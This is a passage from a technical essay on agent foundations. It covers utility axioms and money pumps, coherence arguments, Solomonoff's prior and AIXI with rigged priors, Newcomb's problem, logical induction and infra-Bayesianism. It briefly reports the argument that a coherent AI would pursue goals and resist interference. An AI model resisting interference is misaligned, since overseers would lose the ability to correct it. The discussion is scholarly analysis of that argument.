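The first term corrects the tube's own error and the second evens out differences between neighbours. A cognitive scientist sees no agent here, because the cell has no working memory and no representation of a goal. They expect that solving one maze will not help the cell with the next. A developmental biologist sees many competent parts pursuing local goals, and expects the whole to adapt to new kinds of disturbance. A computer scientist sees an optimisation algorithm running on an unusual material. Hallgren concludes that none of them is simply wrong.

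The example supports him less than he suggests. His feedback equation has no term that thickens a busy tube or starves an idle one, so it is hard to see how it would select the shortest path. Several models can also be useful without being equally good. The four fields make different predictions about learning and new disturbances, and experimenters can find out which are right.

According to *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, the biologist Michael Levin draws this conclusion himself. He considers it mostly futile for philosophers to sort things into agents and non-agents, and wants experiments to determine which kind of model lets people predict and control a system most efficiently. The same standard answers another reader's challenge to Wyeth to rule out that physics itself is an agent trying to minimise a quantity called action. A thrown ball follows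 the path that this goal picks out, but Newton's laws give the same path just as briefly, so calling the ball an agent gains nothing.

A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* argued that agency can be real and worth studying scientifically even if it is a way of modelling. The argument relies on the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that a concept useful in a scientific theory is as natural a kind as many others in biology. On that view, theorists can go on studying agency without finding its essence. But they lose the guarantee that a model will keep working, because a description chosen for compressing a system's past behaviour may fail when the system becomes more capable.

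### Ngo's change of mind

By March 2022 Ngo had become less sceptical. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he told Filan that one could hope for a more precise theory of intelligence, citing the history of the concept of energy as a comparison. By 2025 he was looking for a "scale-free" theory of agency, in which the same principles would apply to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. He proposed treating an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents. If researchers could recognise the subagents inside an AI, they might detect lies by watching which ones were active, though he said he would pursue the theory even without that application. One critic thought such a theory might predict that a company plans about as far ahead as it would take its rivals to bankrupt it, but not how millions of people cooperate to reach the Moon.

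Ngo's *Agents as webs of beliefs* (2026) informally sketches a theory in which actions and goals are kinds of belief. Each belief is roughly consistent with its neighbours but not necessarily with all the others. An action is a belief that comes true because the agent holds it, as when the nervous system responds to the belief "I will move my arm" by moving the arm.

Ngo explains goals with the example of a race. A runner has a 36% chance of winning after training this month and a 4% chance without training. If *t* is the probability of training, then

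P(win) = 0.36*t* + 0.04(1 − *t*) = 0.04 + 0.32*t*.

At first *t* is 0.25, so P(win) is 0.12. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats a goal as a belief that the agent holds artificially high. If the runner fixes P(win) at 0.28 and restores consistency by changing only *t*, then *t* rises to 0.75. This is an improvement, but a runner who cares only about winning should train for certain. If the runner instead fixes P(win) at 0.5, no value of *t* restores consistency, because the formula never exceeds 0.36, and the runner has to adopt a false belief about the benefits of training.

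Ngo therefore suggests that a goal influences a belief without determining it, and he calls this influence a drive. A drive hardly moves the 36% and the 4%, because evidence constrains them, but it can raise *t* nearly to 1, because whatever the runner believes about training comes true and so nothing constrains that belief. Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limiting case in which drives are arbitrarily weak compared with evidence, so that goals still determine actions but no longer distort beliefs. He credits a version of this idea to a researcher who goes by Davidad.

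Ngo has clearly retracted his general scepticism. He now says that there are deep, principled theories of intelligence yet to be discovered. But he has not revisited his nine examples from 2018, and has said that he would have to reread the essay to know exactly how close he now is to the view it criticised. He still does not accept AIXI or expected-utility maximisation as a starting point. Perfect rationality appears in his new theory only as a limit, though he now thinks it might be possible to define a utility function at that limit, which is more than he expected in 2020. His old remark that there is no canonical way to scale him up also holds up quite well, because a web of beliefs can settle into several self-consistent states and evidence alone does not determine which.

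Ngo's conversion is only weak evidence that such a theory exists. *Agents as webs of beliefs* contains no theorem, and he lists basic questions he can't yet answer, such as what makes a statement true when its concepts are not themselves true or false.

### How anyone would know that the confusion had gone

A realist can hope to recognise success as Gödel did, when independent definitions agree. Researchers who expect no canonical theory need another test, and they can't rely on a feeling of understanding, for the reason Benson-Tilsen gave when discussing biologists after Linnaeus.

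A new theory can solve a known puzzle but create another. Ngo blames the five-and-ten problem on the step in which an agent compares all its options and takes the best. His webs have no such step, but he concedes that without it a web may get stuck in a poor state with no way to jump to a better one.

A commenter on *We are confused about agency* proposed a more practical test of confusion. Nuclear engineers are not confused about nuclear physics, because they can design a power station knowing its output and radiation in advance, and can prepare for the ways it might fail. The commenter wanted to be able to design agents with the same clarity. Reactor engineers use an exact concept, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction is steady when this number is 1, and grows about 2.7 times in a hundred generations when it is 1.01. To find the number for a particular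 reactor, engineers also need measured properties of uranium, water and steel, but having to measure these does not make them confused about nuclear physics.

Demski distinguished two abilities that an exact model of agency might mean. The first is building an agent from the ground up, whatever the materials. The second is predicting in broad strokes what an agent will do before anyone runs it, which he expected to remain much more approximate. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* interprets him as believing that the first ability would help with the second, even for AI that nobody designed from the theory. Someone who claims to be less confused than before could test that belief by writing down what a newly trained system will do in a situation where nobody has tried it, and then trying it.

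## Whether mathematics singles out one ideal agent

According to Demski, agent foundations inherited its picture of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory. If that picture is Schelling mathematics, people who start from unrelated definitions should arrive at the same agent, as logicians in the 1930s arrived at the same computable functions. Three theories supply different parts of the picture. Expected utility theory covers how to choose consistently, universal induction covers what to believe before seeing any evidence, and decision theory covers how an agent should work out the consequences of its actions.

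### Four axioms and a scale

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked when somebody's choices between gambles fit a single scale of value. They called a gamble with known probabilities a lottery. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z gives X with probability *p* and otherwise gives Z. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, lists their four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

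- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one of them at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

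Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a book and a book to nothing, and is indifferent between the book and a 30% chance of the holiday. If getting nothing has utility 0 and the holiday has utility 1, the book must have utility 0.3. On a scale where getting nothing has utility 32 and the holiday 212, the book has utility 86, just as 30 degrees Celsius is 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The agent's preferences leave only the zero point and the unit open. On the first scale, for example, the book couldn't have utility 0.4, because the agent would then refuse to trade it for a 35% chance of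 the holiday, a trade this agent would accept.

The theorem puts no limit on what the agent may want. An agent that would rather have nothing than the holiday can also satisfy the axioms.

Others reached expected utility by different routes. Leonard Savage derived an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem starts instead from policies that no rival can beat in some circumstances without doing worse in others. Yudkowsky, whom Thornley quotes, describes results like these as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". Convergence of this kind made computability canonical, but these results don't quite agree. Preferences determine a single set of probabilities in Savage's theory, but usually not in a later version by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. In their version, two people can have the same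 preferences throughout even if one thinks rain 50% likely and gives it a utility of −1, against 1 for a dry day, while the other thinks it 25% likely and gives it −2, against ⅔.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for why an agent should satisfy the axioms is that it would otherwise lose money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a money-pump argument as one showing that an otherwise rational agent who violates some requirement would, in a possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what it was facing.

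The simplest pump works on circular preferences, such as those of the drinker who keeps paying a penny to swap tea, coffee and juice. Violations of independence are more common. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 80% of respondents preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so independence requires the same choice in both. Suppose someone with both majority preferences holds ticket A in a draw where a quarter of the tickets go through. If it goes through, ticket A pays 3,000, while ticket B has an 80% chance of paying 4,000. This person would pay a pound before the draw to exchange A for B, and another pound to change back if the ticket goes through.

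This pump works only on people who do not look ahead, since anyone who foresaw the second exchange would refuse the first. Gustafsson's definition excludes pumps that can be avoided this way, and he builds more elaborate ones for each of the four axioms. But according to Thornley, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Two objections to coherence

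Many writers on AI safety have argued from such results that a very capable AI would be coherent, meaning that its choices could be described as maximising one expected utility, and that it would therefore pursue goals and resist interference. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah objected that this does not follow, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For any agent, one can assign utility 1 to each history of the world in which it does what it actually does, and 0 to all the others, so even an agent that lies on the ground twitching maximises expected utility perfectly. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but defends a connection between coherence and goals.

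Shah's construction depends on redescribing outcomes, which is normal. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to either child. An expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to each of those outcomes. One can defend the mother by counting "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Ann gets the treat". This defence is reasonable, but if anyone may divide outcomes as finely as they like, nobody can violate the axioms. So the theory constrains preferences only after somebody decides which differences between outcomes count, and the axioms don't specify those differences.

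The best reply is Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She pointed out that coherence can change how likely a behaviour is without making any impossible. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, and not only on what an observer could read into its actions. Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for what it had at $5. If the assistant wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose that it just likes that sequence of purchases.

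Grace expects such changes to be small. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to acquire an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will then waste less and pursue much the same things more effectively. She concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

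I would add only that developers often train agents by scoring the results they achieve, and this training penalises going round in circles.

These are good reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but they don't follow from the four axioms. They depend on how minds change and how companies train them.

Thornley's objection concerns completeness. He argues that none of the usual theorems shows that an agent that fails to maximise expected utility must choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses, the best-known betting arguments constrain only an agent's beliefs, and Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

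Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. Such an agent could lose a dollar to a pump by exchanging the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, but nothing forces it to make the second exchange. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything the agent likes less than an option it has already turned down. He proves that this policy protects the agent from every pump of this kind without ever making it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

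One commenter answered with a small theorem of their own. If a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any world to any other, and nobody can money-pump the agent, then its preferences cannot be cyclic. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and the commenter agreed that assuming such a function exists already assumes completeness. In the end they disagreed mainly about which results to call coherence theorems.

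Another reply is that Thornley's agent looks coherent from outside. It gave up the egg and the dollar for the album, then refused to trade the album for the egg alone, just as an agent that had valued the album more than the egg all along would have done. This is true, but a different order of offers could have produced the opposite ranking, so the ranking depends partly on the agent's history.

The requirement of transitivity may also cause trouble. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now seems better, since the boxes were equally promising before. But whichever way the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer the contents of the left box to those of the right. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences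 will violate transitivity if it forbids them to rank one option below another when the first never turns out worse. If Doody is right, Thornley's agent must give up either that principle or Thornley's guarantee.

Expected utility theory also has close variants. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that an agent who satisfies suitable versions of the other axioms, but not completeness, has a set of utility functions and prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set agrees. The classical agent is the special case with one function. When the functions disagree, somebody still has to choose a rule for acting. The formula for expected utility is therefore canonical for agents with complete preferences over an agreed list of outcomes, but requiring completeness, listing the outcomes and setting the goals are all choices.

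### The universal prior

An agent also needs probabilities to start from. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to get them from computability theory. Take a universal machine *U*, which can run any program, and feed it random bits. The universal prior gives a string *x* the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), summed over the programs *p* that make *U* print something beginning with *x*.

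Here |*p*| is the length of the program in bits. A fair coin produces a particular 10-bit program about once in a thousand attempts and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so short programs contribute most to the sum. The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to shorter ones.

The obvious worry is the choice of *U*, and the invariance theorem partly answers it. Let *K*ᵤ(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints *x* on machine *U*, and *K*ᵥ(*x*) the same for another universal machine *V*. Then

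|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*,

where *c* depends on the two machines but not on *x*. The proof is simple: *U* can run any program for *V* after reading an interpreter, and the interpreter has a fixed length.

A fixed difference can still reverse early predictions. For example, two predictors, one using *U* and the other *V*, might consider only two rules for a sequence of bits, "always 1" and "1 for the first twenty places, then always 0". The shortest programs for these rules have 5 and 12 bits on *U*, and 12 and 5 bits on *V*. The first twenty bits fit both rules equally well, so each predictor's odds stay at 2⁷ to 1, or 128 to 1, in favour of the rule with the shorter program on its machine. For the twenty-first bit, the predictor using *U* is 99.2% sure of a 1, and the predictor using *V* is 99.2% sure of a 0. That bit eliminates one of the rules, and the predictors agree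 from then on.

For prediction, a bad choice of machine does limited harm. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the number of mistakes on any computable sequence without randomness is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds only a constant number of mistakes. But that constant can be arbitrarily large. With *c* at 1,000 bits, two predictors could start with odds that differ by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. This difference hardly matters over a billion observations, but it matters a great deal after only forty.

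### AIXI and its machine

AIXI combines the universal prior with expected utility. At each step *t* it takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*ₜ. If its life ends at step *m*, it chooses

*a*ₜ = arg max{*a*ₜ} Σ{*e*ₜ} max{*a*ₜ₊₁} Σ{*e*ₜ₊₁} … max{*a*ₘ} Σ{*e*ₘ} (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ{*p*} 2^(−|*p*|).

The curly brackets show what each operation ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program *p* that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, makes *U* produce the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₘ, so it weighs every computable world that fits both the past and one imagined future. The round brackets hold the total reward in that future. Each Σ{*e*} averages over what the world might do next, and with each max{*a*}, Hutter assumes that AIXI will make the best choice when the time comes. "Arg max" selects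 the present action with the highest result. Hutter did not need to divide by the probability of the past, because that probability is the same for every action.

The choice of machine matters much more once the agent can act. For example, a device might have two buttons and only two possible programs behind it. Under both programs, the left button gives a reward of 1 every time. Under a 3-bit program, pressing the right button ends all rewards for ever. Under a 5-bit program, the right button gives 3 every time. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives the 3-bit program a probability of 80%. The right button is then worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per press, so AIXI presses the left. It receives 1, as both programs predicted, so it learns nothing about which is true and presses the left button again. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the right button is worth 2.4, and AIXI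 presses it at once. If the right button does give 3, these two agents will never come to agree, because the first never presses it and so never sees the evidence.

Leike and Hutter turned this difficulty into theorems. Their "dogmatic prior" starts from any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They scale rewards so that a life is worth between 0 and 1, and let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over worlds. They then define a world ν that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. The dogmatic prior is

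ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

which still gives some weight to every computable world and so counts as universal. While the agent conforms, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no evidence can reduce its belief in ν below 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, it stays about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. Departing from the policy is worth less than 0.01, and so AIXI conforms as long as it expects conforming to be worth more than that.

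The rigged machine can still be close to the ordinary one in some respects. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, programs for the ordinary machine need only seven extra bits to run on the rigged one when ε is 0.01. Programs for the rigged machine need more to run on the ordinary one, because the interpreter has to include the policy.

Another of their constructions, the "indifference prior", uses a machine that reads the first *m* bits of a program as a key for scrambling the agent's first *m* actions. Averaged over all keys, the probability of each outcome is the same whatever those actions are, so every policy is optimal for an agent that cares only about those *m* steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's 2016 doctoral thesis, adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

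 As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also points out, the indifference prior stops working if the agent's horizon grows while the machine stays the same.

These priors undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable worlds, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the test and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter proved that if the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that there is a machine on which doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one, and every policy meets this condition because for each one there are worlds that reward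 it and penalize the others. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory".

A defender can answer that nobody would build a dogmatic prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine. One could require that it have short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but then somebody has to choose the reference machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to remove that choice. He imagined universal machines that simulate one another at random, each more likely to simulate those for which it has a short interpreter. If the process settled into stable proportions, those proportions would give every machine a weight that nobody had chosen. Müller proved that no such stable proportions exist for the set of all machines, and argued that other attempts to remove the dependence on a chosen machine would fail too.

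*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging on the best actions, and recommends adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. It would eventually press the right-hand button. If that button ended all payments, however, the agent would have done better to keep its original bias against pressing it. Leike and Hutter had already warned that an agent can meet a long-run standard of optimality by entering a trap, because no action it takes there can be a mistake.

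AIXI Labs expects trained agents to come to resemble "some version of AIXI". Unless the prior is restricted, that prediction rules out almost nothing, because for any computable policy, some version of AIXI does about as well in every world. The founders would have to specify which priors they mean. Versions of AIXI can differ in other ways too. In December 2025, Wyeth announced on LessWrong a version that uses general utility functions instead of rewards. Some programs stop producing percepts, so a designer who uses such functions must also decide how much utility to assign to a history that ends.

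The set of computable hypotheses is as canonical as computability itself. The choice of machine matters less for prediction as evidence accumulates, but it may always matter for action. Leike and Hutter's work also shows that every universal prior has others close to it, because shifting some of its weight to any computable world produces another universal prior. In the landscape of *Finding pi and G in Mathland*, AIXI is a region in which no single point is special.

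### Newcomb's problem

People who agreed on an agent's goals and prior could still disagree about what it should do. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

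Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities, P(*o* | *a*). Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under this theory, the agent should take one box, even if the predictor were right only 51% of the time.

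In causal decision theory, only the effects of an action count, and the contents of the box are already settled. If *q* is the probability that it holds the million, taking the one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so under this theory the agent should take both whatever *q* is.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor was right because it worked out what the agent's procedure would output. The agent should therefore choose the output that would have the best results if every computation of the procedure produced it, which means taking one box.

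The theories also disagree in other cases. In the smoking lesion, a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, a driver who reads faces well will rescue someone from the desert only if that person is going to pay on reaching town.

| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
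| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Hitchhiker, once in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

Some evidential theorists dispute the verdict listed for them on the smoking lesion problem. They argue that an agent who notices its own liking for cigarettes already has evidence that it has the lesion, and that choosing to smoke adds none.

An obvious way to choose is by who ends up richer, which favors one-boxers. Defenders of causal theory answer that the predictor has simply decided to reward irrational people. But before the prediction, a causal agent would pay up to $979,000 to become the kind of agent that takes one box, so a causal agent that could rewrite itself would not remain one in that situation. Functional theory also has awkward cases. The philosopher William MacAskill imagined an agent who can see a bomb in the left box and can pay $100 to take the right box instead.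 An almost infallible predictor put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right box. Functional theory recommends the left box because agents who choose it almost never find a bomb in it. The theory also depends on working out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not give, and the five-and-ten problem shows that nobody has a satisfactory account of that.

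Representation theorems do not settle the dispute either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with lotteries and leave open which lottery an action amounts to. Bolker and Jeffrey's theorem supports the evidential formula, and in 1999 James Joyce proved one that supports the causal formula. AIXI is not neutral either, because Leike and Hutter require that later actions never affect earlier percepts. If AIXI played Newcomb's game many times with an opaque box, it could learn that taking one box pays. But if the box were transparent, AIXI would see the million before acting, and in every world it considers, its choice could not affect what it had already seen.

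Logicians accepted Turing's definition of computability within a few years, but philosophers were still divided over Newcomb's problem half a century after Nozick's paper. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. The rival decision theories do agree in a large class of ordinary problems, where nothing depends on the agent's decision except through what the decision causes, and that common part may well be canonical. Outside it, an experiment can't settle the disagreement the way a measurement can settle one about the gravitational constant, because the rival theorists already agree about how much money each kind of agent will take home.

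## Whether results about ideal agents hold for limited ones

AIXI and the agents in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can do any calculation without using up time or memory. Physical agents have limited amounts of both, so a theory of ideal agents applies to them only if its results still hold, at least roughly, under those limits. Some theorists define what it means to reason well with limited resources. Others prove facts about every system that performs well enough, whatever its internal structure.

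### Faster ways to multiply

Kosoy and a commenter discussed multiplying tables of numbers, a useful test case for theories of limited agents because the faster methods are also more complicated. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, though with more additions. The entries can themselves be tables, so the saving repeats each time one splits a large table into quarters. A table with 1,024 rows allows ten rounds of splitting, which cuts the number of multiplications from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 280 million. For tables with *n* rows, the number of steps grows as about *n*^2.8 instead of *n*³. Later methods reach about *n*^2.4 but take long papers to explain.

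Kosoy replied that people could understand the subject even if the series of better methods never ended. In 1982, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had come close to proving that it never ends. They showed that for any single method of Strassen's general type, there is another with a lower exponent. One short theorem therefore covers infinitely many complicated methods, and Kosoy is right that complicated algorithms do not rule out a simple theory of what algorithms can achieve. Kosoy also noted that anyone who only wants to multiply matrices in polynomial time can use a simple algorithm.

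The theoretical limit matters little in practice, though. The methods near *n*^2.4 are faster than simpler ones only on tables far too big for any computer, so programmers mostly use the ordinary method, arranged to suit the chip's memory, and occasionally Strassen's. They find out which is faster on a given machine by timing both.

### Reasoning with too little time

The classical account of rationality doesn't allow a reasoner to be unsure whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. The answer follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner gives the claim a probability of 0 or 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a replacement for this account, based on a market.

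A logical inductor is a computable market in mathematical statements that no trader can exploit. Each day the market quotes prices between zero and one dollar for shares in statements, and a theorem prover publishes more proofs. A share pays a dollar if its statement is true, so the price acts as the reasoner's probability. A trader is a program that computes from the prices, in polynomial time, what to buy and sell. Its possible winnings and losses are those it would have under any assignment of true and false to the statements that fits the proofs so far. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible winnings grow without limit.

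Suppose a simple program generates one new provable statement a day, and the market keeps pricing the newest at 60 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and buy again. It never risks more than 60 cents, and it gains 40 cents each round forever. A logical inductor cannot keep underpricing the statements this way, so its prices for new ones must approach a dollar. This holds even if proving each statement takes far longer than pricing it. For statements such as "this extremely distant digit of π is a 7", the price approaches 10 cents if no fast program can find a pattern in the digits.

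Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Every day it combines the traders into a single large trader and looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly to price changes. For example, suppose a statement is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. The definition therefore requires each trader's purchases to change continuously with prices, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

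The algorithm finds those prices by brute force, which makes it useless in practice. A deeper weakness of the guarantees is that nobody can calculate, for each statement, a day after which its price stays within 10 cents of its final value. If somebody could, a program could look up the price on that day and distinguish every theorem, whose price ends at a dollar, from every refutable statement, whose price ends at zero. An argument much like the one against the program H in computability theory shows that no program can do this. One can also replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a million days.

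Logical induction is still an advance on AIXI, because a computer could in principle run it. It also shows that reasoning well about mathematical claims before proving them can be defined precisely. But a physical reasoner runs for a finite number of days, and the theorems place no constraint on the probabilities it assigns on any particular day.

### Worlds too large to model

Besides having limited time, an embedded agent cannot hold a full description of its world, so the truth may be missing from its hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel began publishing a theory for this case, called infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. While an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, which lets the agent describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

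Suppose a delivery robot has a map of a building but no model of the people in it. Taking the bridge succeeds 90% of the time whatever the people do. Crossing the lobby succeeds 99% of the time when the lobby is empty and 50% when it is crowded. A Bayesian robot would need a probability that the lobby is crowded. An infra-Bayesian robot considers every distribution that fits its map, finds the worst expected result of each action, and picks the action whose worst expected result is best. It therefore takes the bridge, and succeeds 90% of the time if the map is right about the bridge. An infra-Bayesian agent with several partial descriptions can also learn from experience which ones hold.

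The theory handles Newcomb's problem by having the agent treat any case in which the predictor is wrong as infinitely good, so these cases never count as the worst. The remaining cases are taking one box and finding $1 million, or taking both and finding $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

Planning for the worst can make an agent too cautious. If the lobby is empty on all but a few days a year, the robot would do better to cross it, but it will keep using the bridge until it adopts a narrower hypothesis about crowds. The learning guarantees also require that the agent can recover from its early mistakes, so they do not apply in worlds where pressing one wrong button ends all rewards. Even with a smaller description of the world, the agent may still lack a fast way to calculate the worst case.

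David Matolcsi, who had studied the theory for some months with Kosoy as a mentor, published a "mostly critical" review on LessWrong in February 2023. His main advice to newcomers was to try the underlying questions in their own way first, because months spent on the theory's technical foundations might bring them no closer to an answer. Two months later he wrote a non-technical introduction to the theory. He objected that the theory took too much effort for what it offered, not that its proofs contained errors. This objection is reasonable, because the theory so far describes good behaviour much better than it describes how to compute it.

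### Predictors that run

Kosoy's 2026 papers on predicting sequences take the opposite approach and start with programs that already run fast. Besides the bound based on straight-line programs, Kosoy proves one based on automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. The automaton reads the digits of a position in the sequence and outputs the symbol at that position. The Thue–Morse sequence, 0110100110010110…, never settles into repeating a block, but an automaton with two states can produce any of its symbols. Counting positions from zero, a symbol is 1 when its position has an odd number of 1s in binary, so the automaton only has to track whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. Position 1,000,000 has seven 1s in binary, so the symbol there is 1. A predictor whose number of mistakes depends on the number of states can therefore do very well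 on this sequence.

The measure depends on the direction in which the automaton reads a position's binary digits. In a sequence that repeats 512 zeros followed by 512 ones, the symbol at each position is the tenth binary digit of that position, counting from the right. An automaton that reads from left to right must store the last ten digits, because the number could end at any point, and so needs 1,024 states. One that reads from right to left only has to count to ten, which takes about a dozen states. In the second paper, Kosoy studies complexity measures based on reading from right to left.

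These predictors have guarantees that apply after a definite number of symbols on a real machine, which logical induction lacks. In exchange, they can exploit only a narrow range of patterns. *Stringological sequence prediction III* is about how much efficiency one must give up to widen that range. If every gain in range reduces efficiency, there may be no single best predictor for limited agents, only a family of compromises. Mathematicians could still have a canonical theory of the whole family, as they may for multiplication, but it would not single out one design.

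### How much a controller must know

Selection theorems derive properties of a system's internals from its performance, so they can apply to systems that nobody designed from a theory.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved one of the simplest. A controller in state *C* acts on a system whose initial state *X* is uncertain, and the system ends in state *X*′. Good control often means making the final state predictable, so Touchette and Lloyd measure success by the fall in Shannon's entropy *H*, the number of bits of uncertainty. Their bound is

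*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′) ≤ *B* + *I*(*X*; *C*).

*B* is the largest fall that a blind controller, whose actions don't depend on *X*, could achieve from any starting distribution. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which learning *C* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Each bit of control beyond *B* therefore requires at least one bit of information about the system.

In their example, the system is a single random bit, which starts with one bit of entropy, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping the bit without seeing it leaves it just as uncertain, so *B* is zero. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the final state is always 0. This reduces entropy by one bit and uses one bit of information, exactly as much as the bound requires.

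Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also work out the case of a sensor that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the final state is 1 in 10% of cases, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Entropy has fallen by 0.53 bits, which equals the information the sensor supplied.

But information does not guarantee better control. If the bit starts as 0 in 90% of cases, the same sensor still supplies about 0.21 bits of information. Yet a controller that acts on its readings ends with the bit at 1 in 10% of cases, the same as if it had done nothing.

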